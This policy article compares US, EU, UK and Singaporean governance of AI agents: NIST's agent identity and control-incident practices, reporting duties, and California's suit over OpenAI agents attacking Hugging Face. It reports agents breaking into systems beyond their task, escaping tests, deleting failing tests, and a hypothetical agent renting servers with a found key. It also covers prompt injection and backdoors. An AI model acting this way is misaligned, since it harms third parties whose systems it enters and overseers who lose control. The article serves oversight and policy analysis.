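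AISI is a research organisation within a government department, and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, from 10 to 13 November, and published the results about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. The results support OpenAI's classification of the model as "Critical" for cyber capability. The "Critical" threshold is part of OpenAI's safety policy, so the company could change it without asking Parliament.

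Making a particular score on these tests a condition for selling an agent would be premature, because the automated judges are too unreliable and a pass means little if the model knew it was being tested. The case is stronger for requiring developers to give institutes access before release and to publish what the institutes find. Such a rule would not depend on a perfect test, and customers could see results like those from Zero Energy before deciding what to connect a new model to.

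## What is the United States doing about agents?

AISI's American counterpart is a centre within NIST, the US standards institute. For most of 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to ANSI (2026), it was formerly the US AI Safety Institute and is the government's main contact for companies that want to collaborate on testing commercial AI. NIST is not a regulator, so its advice on agents is voluntary. It spent the first months of 2026 mostly asking questions, but by October it was giving detailed advice to the companies that build the most capable agents.

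### The January request for information

On 8 January the centre asked developers, deployers and security researchers how to secure agents, and gave them until 9 March to answer. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers systems that make lasting changes outside themselves, such as an agent that deletes customer records. It excludes ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. It also does not focus on flaws that any software can have, such as a faulty login check.

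NIST was interested in three groups of threats that exist because an agent contains a model:

- Attackers may feed the model harmful data, either through prompt injection or by tampering with its training material.
- Somebody may deliberately build a backdoor into the model, so that it misbehaves when it meets a particular trigger.
- A model that nobody has tampered with may still do damage, for example through "specification gaming", in which it satisfies the wording of a goal in a way its user never intended.

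An agent told to make all of a program's tests pass might delete the tests that fail. NIST listed this kind of risk six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but did not publish its own detailed advice on it until October.

NIST asked how far companies can reverse an agent's unwanted actions, what a model's developer should tell companies that build agents on the model, and what strengths and drawbacks other countries' approaches have. It also asked which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities if they became mandatory or public. This worry is reasonable because a detailed description of an agent's defences also helps an attacker, but developers could use the same argument to justify telling their customers very little.

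NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* says responses to the request will inform voluntary guidelines and CAISI's own evaluations of agents.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST launched a broader programme on 17 February. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* notes that agents can now work by themselves for hours, but that their usefulness depends on how well they connect to other systems. If companies' agents use different protocols, one company's agent may be unable to book anything through another's service. NIST fears that this problem and doubts about reliability could lead to "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". Its stated aims include getting agents to work securely on behalf of their users and "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

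The initiative has three pillars, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes in more detail:

- Industry leads the writing of technical standards. NIST holds meetings, looks for gaps, writes voluntary guidelines and supports American leadership in international standards bodies.
- Open-source communities develop the protocols through which agents communicate. The National Science Foundation, which funds research, invests in the development and security of such software.
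- NIST does research on agent identity and develops security tests, whose results could also help consumers compare products.

The comparison of products could be quite valuable, since most developers of prominent agents publish no safety results for them.

The announcement promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead" without giving dates, so it is hard to call anything formally late. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on barriers to AI adoption in particular industries, including finance. The most visible results since then are two articles on agent identity and, somewhat separately, the October practices for handling incidents. Neither gives an ordinary company a complete guide to securing an agent it already uses, so the company still has to turn to the May guidance that two US agencies wrote with four foreign partners.

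Part of the delay comes from the plan to have industry write the standards. NIST can organise meetings and point out gaps, but it cannot make competing companies agree by a certain date.

### Why does an agent need its own identity?

The work on identity is further along. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project that would apply existing identity standards to agents. Two of the difficult questions it raises are how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources, since the combination may be more sensitive than any one of them.

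Existing habits cause trouble when people apply them to agents. Suppose a department head wants an agent to file her travel expenses, and she gives it her password because that is the quickest way. She can also approve her staff's claims of up to $10,000, so the agent can too. If the agent approves a false claim, the log shows that she approved it. To withdraw the agent's access, she has to change her password.

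She could instead run the agent on her laptop under her own user account, so it never needs the password. It would still act in her name with all her rights, and it might come across other passwords in her files. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August article by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that both shortcuts undermine "non-repudiation", the ability to prove who carried out an action. If the department head says the agent approved the false claim, her company cannot easily tell whether she is right.

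It is better for the agent to have its own identity, linked to hers. Under OAuth, a common standard for delegating access, she logs in to the expenses system herself and grants the agent limited permission. The system then issues the agent a token, a digital pass that might let it file claims for her but not approve any for the next hour. The log can show that the agent filed a claim on her behalf, and she can cancel the token without changing her password.

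Anyone who copies one of the simplest tokens can use it. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend a method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the agent must also prove that it holds a secret key, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

Organisations commonly take shortcuts with agent identity. Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys* reports a survey by the software company Postman of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. A quarter of the organisations already had agents connecting to their live systems. About three in ten let these agents use the same credentials as other software, and about four in ten had not worked out agent identity at all.

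NIST also warns of approval fatigue, and compares it to a trick in which thieves with a stolen password keep sending login requests to the owner's phone until she taps "approve". One remedy is for the user to approve in advance a "flight plan" of what the agent will do, so that it interrupts her less often.

### What the identity project leaves out

Booth and colleagues limited the first stage of the project to agents inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use. The possible use cases are office work, security and software development. They left outside agents, such as a customer's shopping agent, for a possible later stage.

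This is a sensible place to start, but it postpones the problem that shops and banks face. In comments to NIST, industry coalitions asked for reliable ways to distinguish people, agents acting with a person's authority, and malicious bots. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains that current bot detection mostly tries to block automated visitors rather than check whether a customer sent them. A shop that uses it may therefore turn away a genuine customer's agent, which would encourage the customer to give the agent her password. Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that work on credentials for consumers' agents is at an early stage, and that the secure method will also have to be easy to use.

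Some readers who commented on their article raised a different objection, that knowing an agent's identity does not settle what it has the authority to do. The expenses agent with a valid token may still change tools, pass work to another agent or pursue its goal in a way the department head did not anticipate. Each step could be within its permissions while the result is far from what she wanted. Narrow tokens reduce this risk, and the article mentions emerging standards that would reduce an agent's authority each time it delegates work. But no token can establish whether a claim for a hotel room is honest, so the expenses system still needs to check the receipts.

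The project's concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), an August article that also describes poor practices to avoid. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out principles for the systems that issue and manage agents' identities. Both articles appeared on a NIST blog and are not binding.

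The project is supposed to end with a practice guide, including example systems that NIST builds in its laboratories from commercial products. Galluzzo was still presenting the feedback and next steps on 10 November, so the guide probably won't be finished soon. It could also be useful to the government. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that federal agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa.

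NIST also depends on standards that other groups have not finished. Some of that work is happening at the IETF, where how to identify agents came up repeatedly at a recent meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying agents means for the people behind them in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* The question deserves more attention because a credential that ties every agent to its user could help a company trace a fraudulent order, but could also let websites follow that user from one purchase to the next.

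### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

President Trump issued an order on the term "super intelligence" (SI) on 29 September. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA, 2026).

Little else changed. In October, NIST described an SI agent in almost the same words it had used for an AI agent system in January. The main problem is confusion, since someone searching for federal advice on "AI agents" could miss a document about "SI agents".

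### What is a control incident?

The most detailed American document on agents appeared on 16 October and uses the new terminology. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but its practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. gHale (2026) adds in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices are especially relevant to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

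The plan for such advice predated the summer's incidents. In May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) told a NIST workshop in *AI Incident Management* that the government's AI Action Plan called for AI to become part of existing incident response. They were still "sketching the problem space" at that point.

In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits. These limits can be implicit, as long as they serve to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. For example, a developer leaves an agent to speed up a slow program over the weekend. The agent runs short of computing power, finds an engineer's key to a cloud account in an old file and rents twenty servers. This would probably count as a control incident even though nobody had forbidden it, because nobody would have allowed it.

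If the key had expired and the cloud company had refused the request, the case would more likely be a near-miss, the agencies' term for an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near-misses are worth recording because a similar attempt might succeed with a working key.

Whether an action counts as a control incident also depends on its cause. If the agent had rented the servers because a web page about faster programs contained a hidden instruction to do so, the rental would count as instructed, and the agencies would not treat the hidden instruction as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat intentional backdoors the same way. Of the three groups of threats in the January request, only the one that needs no attacker fits the main sense of a control incident.

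The distinction is useful because an agent that obeys a fraudster and an agent that breaks rules on its own initiative need different remedies, and security teams already have procedures for attacks. The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, so an event such as the server rental could be both. A control incident can also involve no hacking, as when an agent moves machinery or makes a payment without authority.

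Investigators often will not know at first whether the agent read a hidden instruction, so they should start by treating the event as a possible control incident. Otherwise, they might lose the evidence they need to find out.

Groups of agents make the definition harder to apply. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents joined an attack and could discuss it on a shared message board. If one agent persuades another to break into a system, the second has in a sense received an instruction. The definition does not make clear whether another agent can be an "adversarial source". It would be better to judge the group as a whole, which the definition allows by referring to "one or more" agents. Otherwise, a developer could classify most of its agents' misconduct as instructed.

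"Significant" is also vague. The agencies tell organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list a system for scoring incidents as future work. Until there is a common scale, developers may disagree about which events to report.

### The ten practices in five stages

The third column below shows how a developer might apply the practices to the agent that rented servers.

| Stage | Practices | The rented servers |
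|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Organisational and staff readiness. | The agent cannot reach old files or cloud companies, and staff have rehearsed stopping it |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Checking and securing the monitors. | An alert sounds at the first rental, and the agent has no way to silence it |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence. 6. Mitigation and shutdown. | Staff save the logs, stop the agent and cancel the servers |
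| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. | Staff look for other exposed keys before restarting |
| Report | 8. Coordination with affected parties. 9. Notifying government. 10. Sharing information publicly. | The developer tells the cloud company and the government, then publishes an account |

Much of the first practice is ordinary security, such as least privilege and limiting network access to a short list of approved destinations. Other parts are specific to agents. Developers should use infrastructure only once where possible, so that an agent cannot leave tools or notes for later runs. They should also limit communication between agents to the intended channels, and look for places where an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or run a model unmonitored.

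The most useful advice is to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An engineer who expects only human mistakes may put off fixing an obscure flaw, which is risky if a thousand agents spend a weekend looking for a way round an obstacle.

The agencies also want clear instructions about the limits of each task. These should prevent some misunderstandings, but some of OpenAI's agents joined the attack even after identifying it as outside their task. The stronger protection is a control policy that sets out responses to particular scenarios in advance and uses software to enforce them automatically. Outside working hours, software can stop an agent faster than an engineer can find out whether she has the authority to do so.

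The agencies recommend that developers test their controls with both people and AI systems. An AI system might itself exceed its limits while looking for weaknesses, so they recommend using one only where this could not harm critical systems. They leave how to test critical systems for future work.

The second practice covers staff and outside contacts. Organisations should run drills, work with independent auditors and evaluators, and give outsiders a way to report that an agent has reached their systems. A reporting channel costs little and could alert the developer days earlier, since the victim may notice an intrusion first.

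The October practices include both notifying the government and informing the public. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from NIST's May workshop, explains why these are different tasks. Information sharing is a continuous exchange from which developers, researchers and governments can learn, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. Developers would probably share more about near-misses if they did not have to treat each one as a formal report. But companies have the strongest reasons to keep quiet about serious incidents, and reporting them is voluntary under the practices.

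### Do the practices neglect victims?

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the agencies' approach leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies partly address this concern in their text by asking developers to coordinate with affected parties and accept reports from them.

The criticism is stronger about what victims can demand. If an unknown agent enters a hospital's computers, the hospital urgently needs to know what the agent copied, whether it left anything behind and who can stop it. The developer may be the only one who knows. The practices are voluntary, so the hospital cannot use them to demand answers, and it is not one of the document's intended readers. A fixed deadline for telling victims what happened would help them more than a general promise to coordinate, but NIST could not make it binding.

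### The September accord and California's lawsuit

On 29 September, the day of the order on terminology, President Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

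The accord covers AI in general, but outside auditors could be particularly useful for agents, because the public accounts of the summer's incidents relied heavily on what the companies chose to disclose. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have no common basis for judging a company's controls. They could start with the October practices, which already describe many of the controls an auditor would want to see. How much the audits achieve will depend on what the auditors may examine and whether they can publish their findings.

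States can act without waiting for the federal government. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The practices that three federal agencies issued in October came too late to show what OpenAI should have known in July. They could matter more in a later case, because they tell developers to expect agents to exploit weaknesses frequently, which will make it harder for a developer to call an escape unforeseeable.

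## How do priorities elsewhere differ from those of the United States?

A common summary is that the United States wants companies to adopt agents and agree on shared protocols, while other governments want accountability and protection. Officials' statements give this summary some support. In February 2026, NIST gave the danger of slow adoption as its main reason for working on agent standards. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to a Euronews report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

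But such statements are weak evidence of what companies have to do. A better test is to imagine the same event in the US, the EU, the UK and Singapore and compare who would have duties in each.

### Case one: an agent pays a fraudster

A joinery workshop with six employees has an agent that orders and pays for timber. While comparing prices, the agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send a deposit to a fraudster's account. The agent sends 4,000 dollars, euros or pounds.

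| Place | Most relevant documents | Whom they address | Expected beforehand | Who must be told afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Joint security guidance of May 2026 (voluntary) | Organisations that build or run agents | Narrow permissions and human approval of high-impact actions | Nobody, unless personal data leaked |
| EU | AI Act (binding); ETSI's security standard (voluntary) | Mainly the agent's provider | Under the Act, little beyond disclosing that the agent is an AI; under the standard, least privilege | The privacy regulator, if a leak of personal data puts people at risk |
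| UK | NCSC advice (voluntary); payment rules (binding) | Organisations that run agents; banks | Limits that do not depend on the model | The bank, to claim a refund; the ICO, if a leak of personal data puts people at risk |
| Singapore | IMDA's framework and CSA's addendum (both voluntary) | Organisations that deploy agents | Approval before payments and checks on untrusted text | The privacy regulator, if a serious leak of personal data occurred |

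Security advice is almost the same everywhere, and American advice is no less strict. In its notice about the May guidance, CISA told organisations not to give agents "broad or unrestricted access".

The AI Act is the only binding AI-specific law in the table, but it gives the workshop little protection because buying timber is not a high-risk use. The owner's chance of recovering the money depends more on payment law, which nobody wrote with agents in mind. The British refund rules cover very small businesses, though the bank might dispute that the payment was unauthorised. American federal law on unauthorised electronic transfers protects consumer accounts but not business accounts, so an American workshop would have to rely on its contract with the bank and on state law.

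The company that sold the agent could also be responsible. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that conceal known security weaknesses or make inaccurate claims about safeguards (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). If the seller had advertised its agent as immune to hidden instructions, the commission would have grounds to investigate. American law therefore provides some accountability in this case, even without a rule on agents.

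### Case two: an agent under test breaks into another company

A developer is testing an unreleased agent's cyber security skills. Without being told to, the agent finds a way onto the internet, enters an accounting firm's servers and copies some files before the developer's staff stop it.

| Place | Most relevant documents | Whom they address | Expected beforehand | Who must be told afterwards |
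|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (federal) | October practices on control incidents (voluntary) | Developers and testers of highly capable agents | Containment, monitoring and shutdown drills | Recommended: those affected, the government and the public |
| US (California) | State law on the most advanced AI (binding) | Large developers | A published account of how they assess the risk of losing control | The state, within 15 days, if the incident meets a high threshold |
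| EU | AI Act (binding); Code of Practice (voluntary) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Assessment and reduction of the risk of losing control | The AI Office, if the incident is "serious" |
| UK | NCSC's interim advice (voluntary) | Organisations that run agents with significant autonomy | A strong sandbox and a way to stop the agent at once | No general duty |
| Singapore | IMDA's framework (voluntary) | Organisations that deploy agents | Isolated environments for risky work | No general duty |

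The US has the document that best fits this case, since NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their October practices for this kind of event. But no federal law clearly requires the developer to report such an event, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. Merken and Scarcella point out that a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors. A break-in that costs a very large company almost nothing may not qualify.

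California's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that state officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. California later sued OpenAI over the same attack, so a company can apparently be sued over an incident it had no duty to report.

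In the EU, the developer would probably report to the AI Office, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers disagree on whether it would have to. Unlike the Lawfare article, Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether that attack was reportable, because it arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident: death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The accounting firm's case would raise the same question, and also whether the Act applies to an unreleased model.

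Even a clear duty to report to the AI Office would not guarantee that the accounting firm learned what had happened, because the European duty is to inform the authorities rather than those affected. The American practices recommend telling those affected, so a developer that followed this voluntary advice could help the victim more than one that did only what EU law requires.

One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Fischer and Presta report that the company waited a month before telling the government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

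Data breach laws often require the organisation that lost the data to report the breach. If a developer's AI agent copied clients' tax records from an accounting firm, the firm might have to notify its clients or a regulator, even though only the developer knew what the agent had copied. A planned US rule would similarly require critical infrastructure operators to report attacks on their own systems. The rule was still awaiting White House review in November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

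The UK has announced more measures than it has put in place. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 12 October, the AI minister promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving agents and said the government would consider how a pending cyber security bill could better protect essential services. A month later, in *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a committee of MPs listed ten gaps in British regulation. These include the lack of statutory powers to examine models, of mandatory incident reporting and of a "power to stop".

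Singapore has considered this kind of case mostly in theory. IMDA, for example, describes a hypothetical break-in at a cloud provider. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) treats secure testing, incident response and the assessment of loss of control as research priorities rather than rules.

### Legal force, responsible party and main harm

In case one, no government has a binding rule that would have required the workshop to limit its agent. General laws on payments, personal data and misleading claims matter more than anything written about agents. In case two, the EU has the most extensive binding duties for developers, although their reach is disputed. In the United States, developers' duties come mainly from state law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.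 The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027.

Comparisons that look only at national policy can miss state laws. A table that Tech Jack Solutions published in the spring lists no binding American requirements for agents. It names a federal task force, whose role is to challenge state AI laws, as one of the enforcement bodies. The table was a reasonable description of federal policy at the time, but a developer in San Francisco would also have needed to check California law.

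Jurisdictions also differ in whom they address. Singapore mostly addresses the organisation that deploys an agent. British regulators do too, and they have also published a joint position on agents that act for consumers. The October practices in the US are for developers. The AI Act gives duties to both the companies that build an agent and those that use it, but puts most of them on providers. The British and Singaporean documents are therefore useful to the workshop, but they give the accounting firm little basis for demands on the developer.

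Officials in different bodies prioritise different harms. NIST worried in February that companies would not adopt agents, and in October that agents would exceed their limits. EU officials emphasise loss of human control, and the AI Act also protects health, safety and fundamental rights. In the UK, the CMA focuses on misled customers and the ICO on personal data, while ministers talk increasingly about national security. Singapore's IMDA concentrates on damaging mistakes by agents that businesses already use.

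### Where the common summary fails

The most cautious advice in either case comes partly from US agencies. CISA and the National Security Agency helped write the May guidance, including its low-risk rule. Both agencies defend computer networks, while NIST works closely with industry, so it is not surprising that their emphases differ. A summary of the American position based only on NIST's February announcement would omit the two security agencies' work on agents.

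Singapore's agentic AI framework is careful about accountability but voluntary, and the government is also promoting adoption. Mayer Brown's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes a new National AI Council that will oversee "AI missions" in manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare. The government is expanding a support scheme to encourage smaller companies to adopt AI.

The British committee likewise says that the UK "must diffuse AI throughout our economy and society", and argues that this will happen only if people trust AI. NIST gives almost the same reason for developing standards. Even the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly to ease the burden on companies.

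American priorities also changed during the year. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the October practices the federal government's most detailed security guidance for the environments where companies test models. The practices followed the summer's escapes from tests, including one that Meta reported. The agencies also want senior executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Although still only advice, this is very different from the earlier focus on listening to companies about barriers to adoption.

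Merken and Scarcella describe a congressional bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another proposal would require companies to show that they have taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. If both became law, the US could have a clearer reporting duty for case two than the EU has now.

The summary is therefore partly true of the aims officials announce, but it is a poor guide to what governments do. All four want people to use agents. They differ more in whether a public authority can compel a developer to act, which mainly separates the EU from the other three.

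### Why do the approaches differ?

Officials seldom explain why their policies differ from other countries', so the reasons have to be inferred largely from their stated aims. The most explicit aim is industrial leadership. NIST wants to cement American "dominance", a word the other three governments avoid. "Standards don't create dominance: they follow it," Gary Phipps of the security startup Helmet Security said in CSO Online's *US dominance of agentic AI at the heart of new NIST initiative* (2026). He noted that NIST's earlier framework for managing AI risk took about two years, by which time the industry had largely formed its own views. His point about speed is fair, but common protocols could still help American companies keep their lead.

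Singapore has a different commercial aim. Its national AI strategy calls for the country to be an "ambitious and pragmatic international partner" and describes this as important to its position as a "trusted hub", according to Yang's *Transnational AI Ethics*. A small country that wants to attract companies from many places has good reason to offer practical guidance they can use alongside other countries' laws.

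Where the developers are based probably matters at least as much. The six companies preparing for audits under the White House accord are all American. The president can invite their executives to sign commitments, while a government elsewhere has to persuade foreign companies to cooperate or control what they sell in its market. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister, said that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. American officials could say the same, but they can more easily put informal pressure on those companies.

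This also gives California unusual influence. How the state carries out its law affects AI governance around the world, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). European customers, who have no vote in California, may benefit when a Californian rule makes a developer improve its testing.

Existing law explains much of the rest. The EU adopted the AI Act before agents spread, so its officials ask how the Act applies to them. The UK has relied on existing regulators with strong powers over consumer protection, finance and data. White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker Singapore* describes the UK as preferring a flexible framework, the US as relying on existing federal laws and guidelines, and Singapore as combining AI frameworks with rules for particular sectors. By that account, the three are more like one another than like the EU.

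Some differences may not last, because governments are still deciding what they want. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the British government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Some gaps in British law may therefore not be deliberate.

### Should governments agree on common rules?

The case for common rules is strongest for incidents like the second one. An agent that reaches the internet can enter a system in any country, and the same few developers supply most of the advanced models. After a single break-in, a company could have to work out whether it owes a report within 15 days in California, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois once their laws take effect, and "without undue delay" in the EU. Each place has its own test of whether an incident is serious enough to report. A shared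 definition and reporting form would save the company time and make it easier for regulators to see when similar failures occurred in several countries.

In GovAI's brief, Zaheed Kara recommends that such a report cover near-misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, which existing rules often omit. He also wants independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, and better ways to establish whose agent was responsible. He suggests piloting some legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. In the October practices, the American government already defines near-misses and asks developers to keep evidence, so it has accepted part of this approach, at least as advice.

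Yang notes that the first Singapore Consensus, written in 2025, compared AI safety to aircraft safety because aircraft manufacturers compete but share an interest in preventing accidents. The comparison is helpful for incident reports, since every developer can learn from another's failed sandbox, but less helpful for deciding what level of risk is acceptable, on which governments may reasonably disagree.

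Governments that adopt the same rules can also repeat the same mistakes. New York and Illinois define a reportable incident essentially as California does, and Fischer and Presta find that no escape so far has clearly met that definition. Companies have only one definition to learn, but all three states may miss the same incidents. If other governments had adopted that definition as an international standard in 2025, correcting it would now be much harder.

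When governments take different approaches, they can learn from one another. The UK could publish advice within weeks of the summer's incidents because it did not need to negotiate a treaty or amend a statute. The EU's experience shows that it is useful to have legal powers ready, but difficult to apply definitions that legislators wrote before the technology was widely used. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, calls the reaction to the incidents a "policy and regulatory whirlwind". Such a period is probably a bad time to settle detailed rules for the whole world.

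NIST openly seeks American leadership in international standards bodies, so other countries might find that a common protocol for agents mostly reflects what American companies have already built. That might still be acceptable for a technical format, since a business benefits if its agent can deal with any supplier, but it would be less acceptable for rules on who pays when an agent is deceived.

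Common rules therefore make most sense for reporting incidents and identifying agents, while each country can keep its own law on refunds, liability and consumer protection. There is some political interest in going further. Soares reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, plans to bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology, and that the heads of several of these companies support the idea of a slowdown. An agreement on pace would be hard to reach and verify. Governments could start with a shared list of officials whom a developer must call, day or night, when its agent enters someone else's systems.
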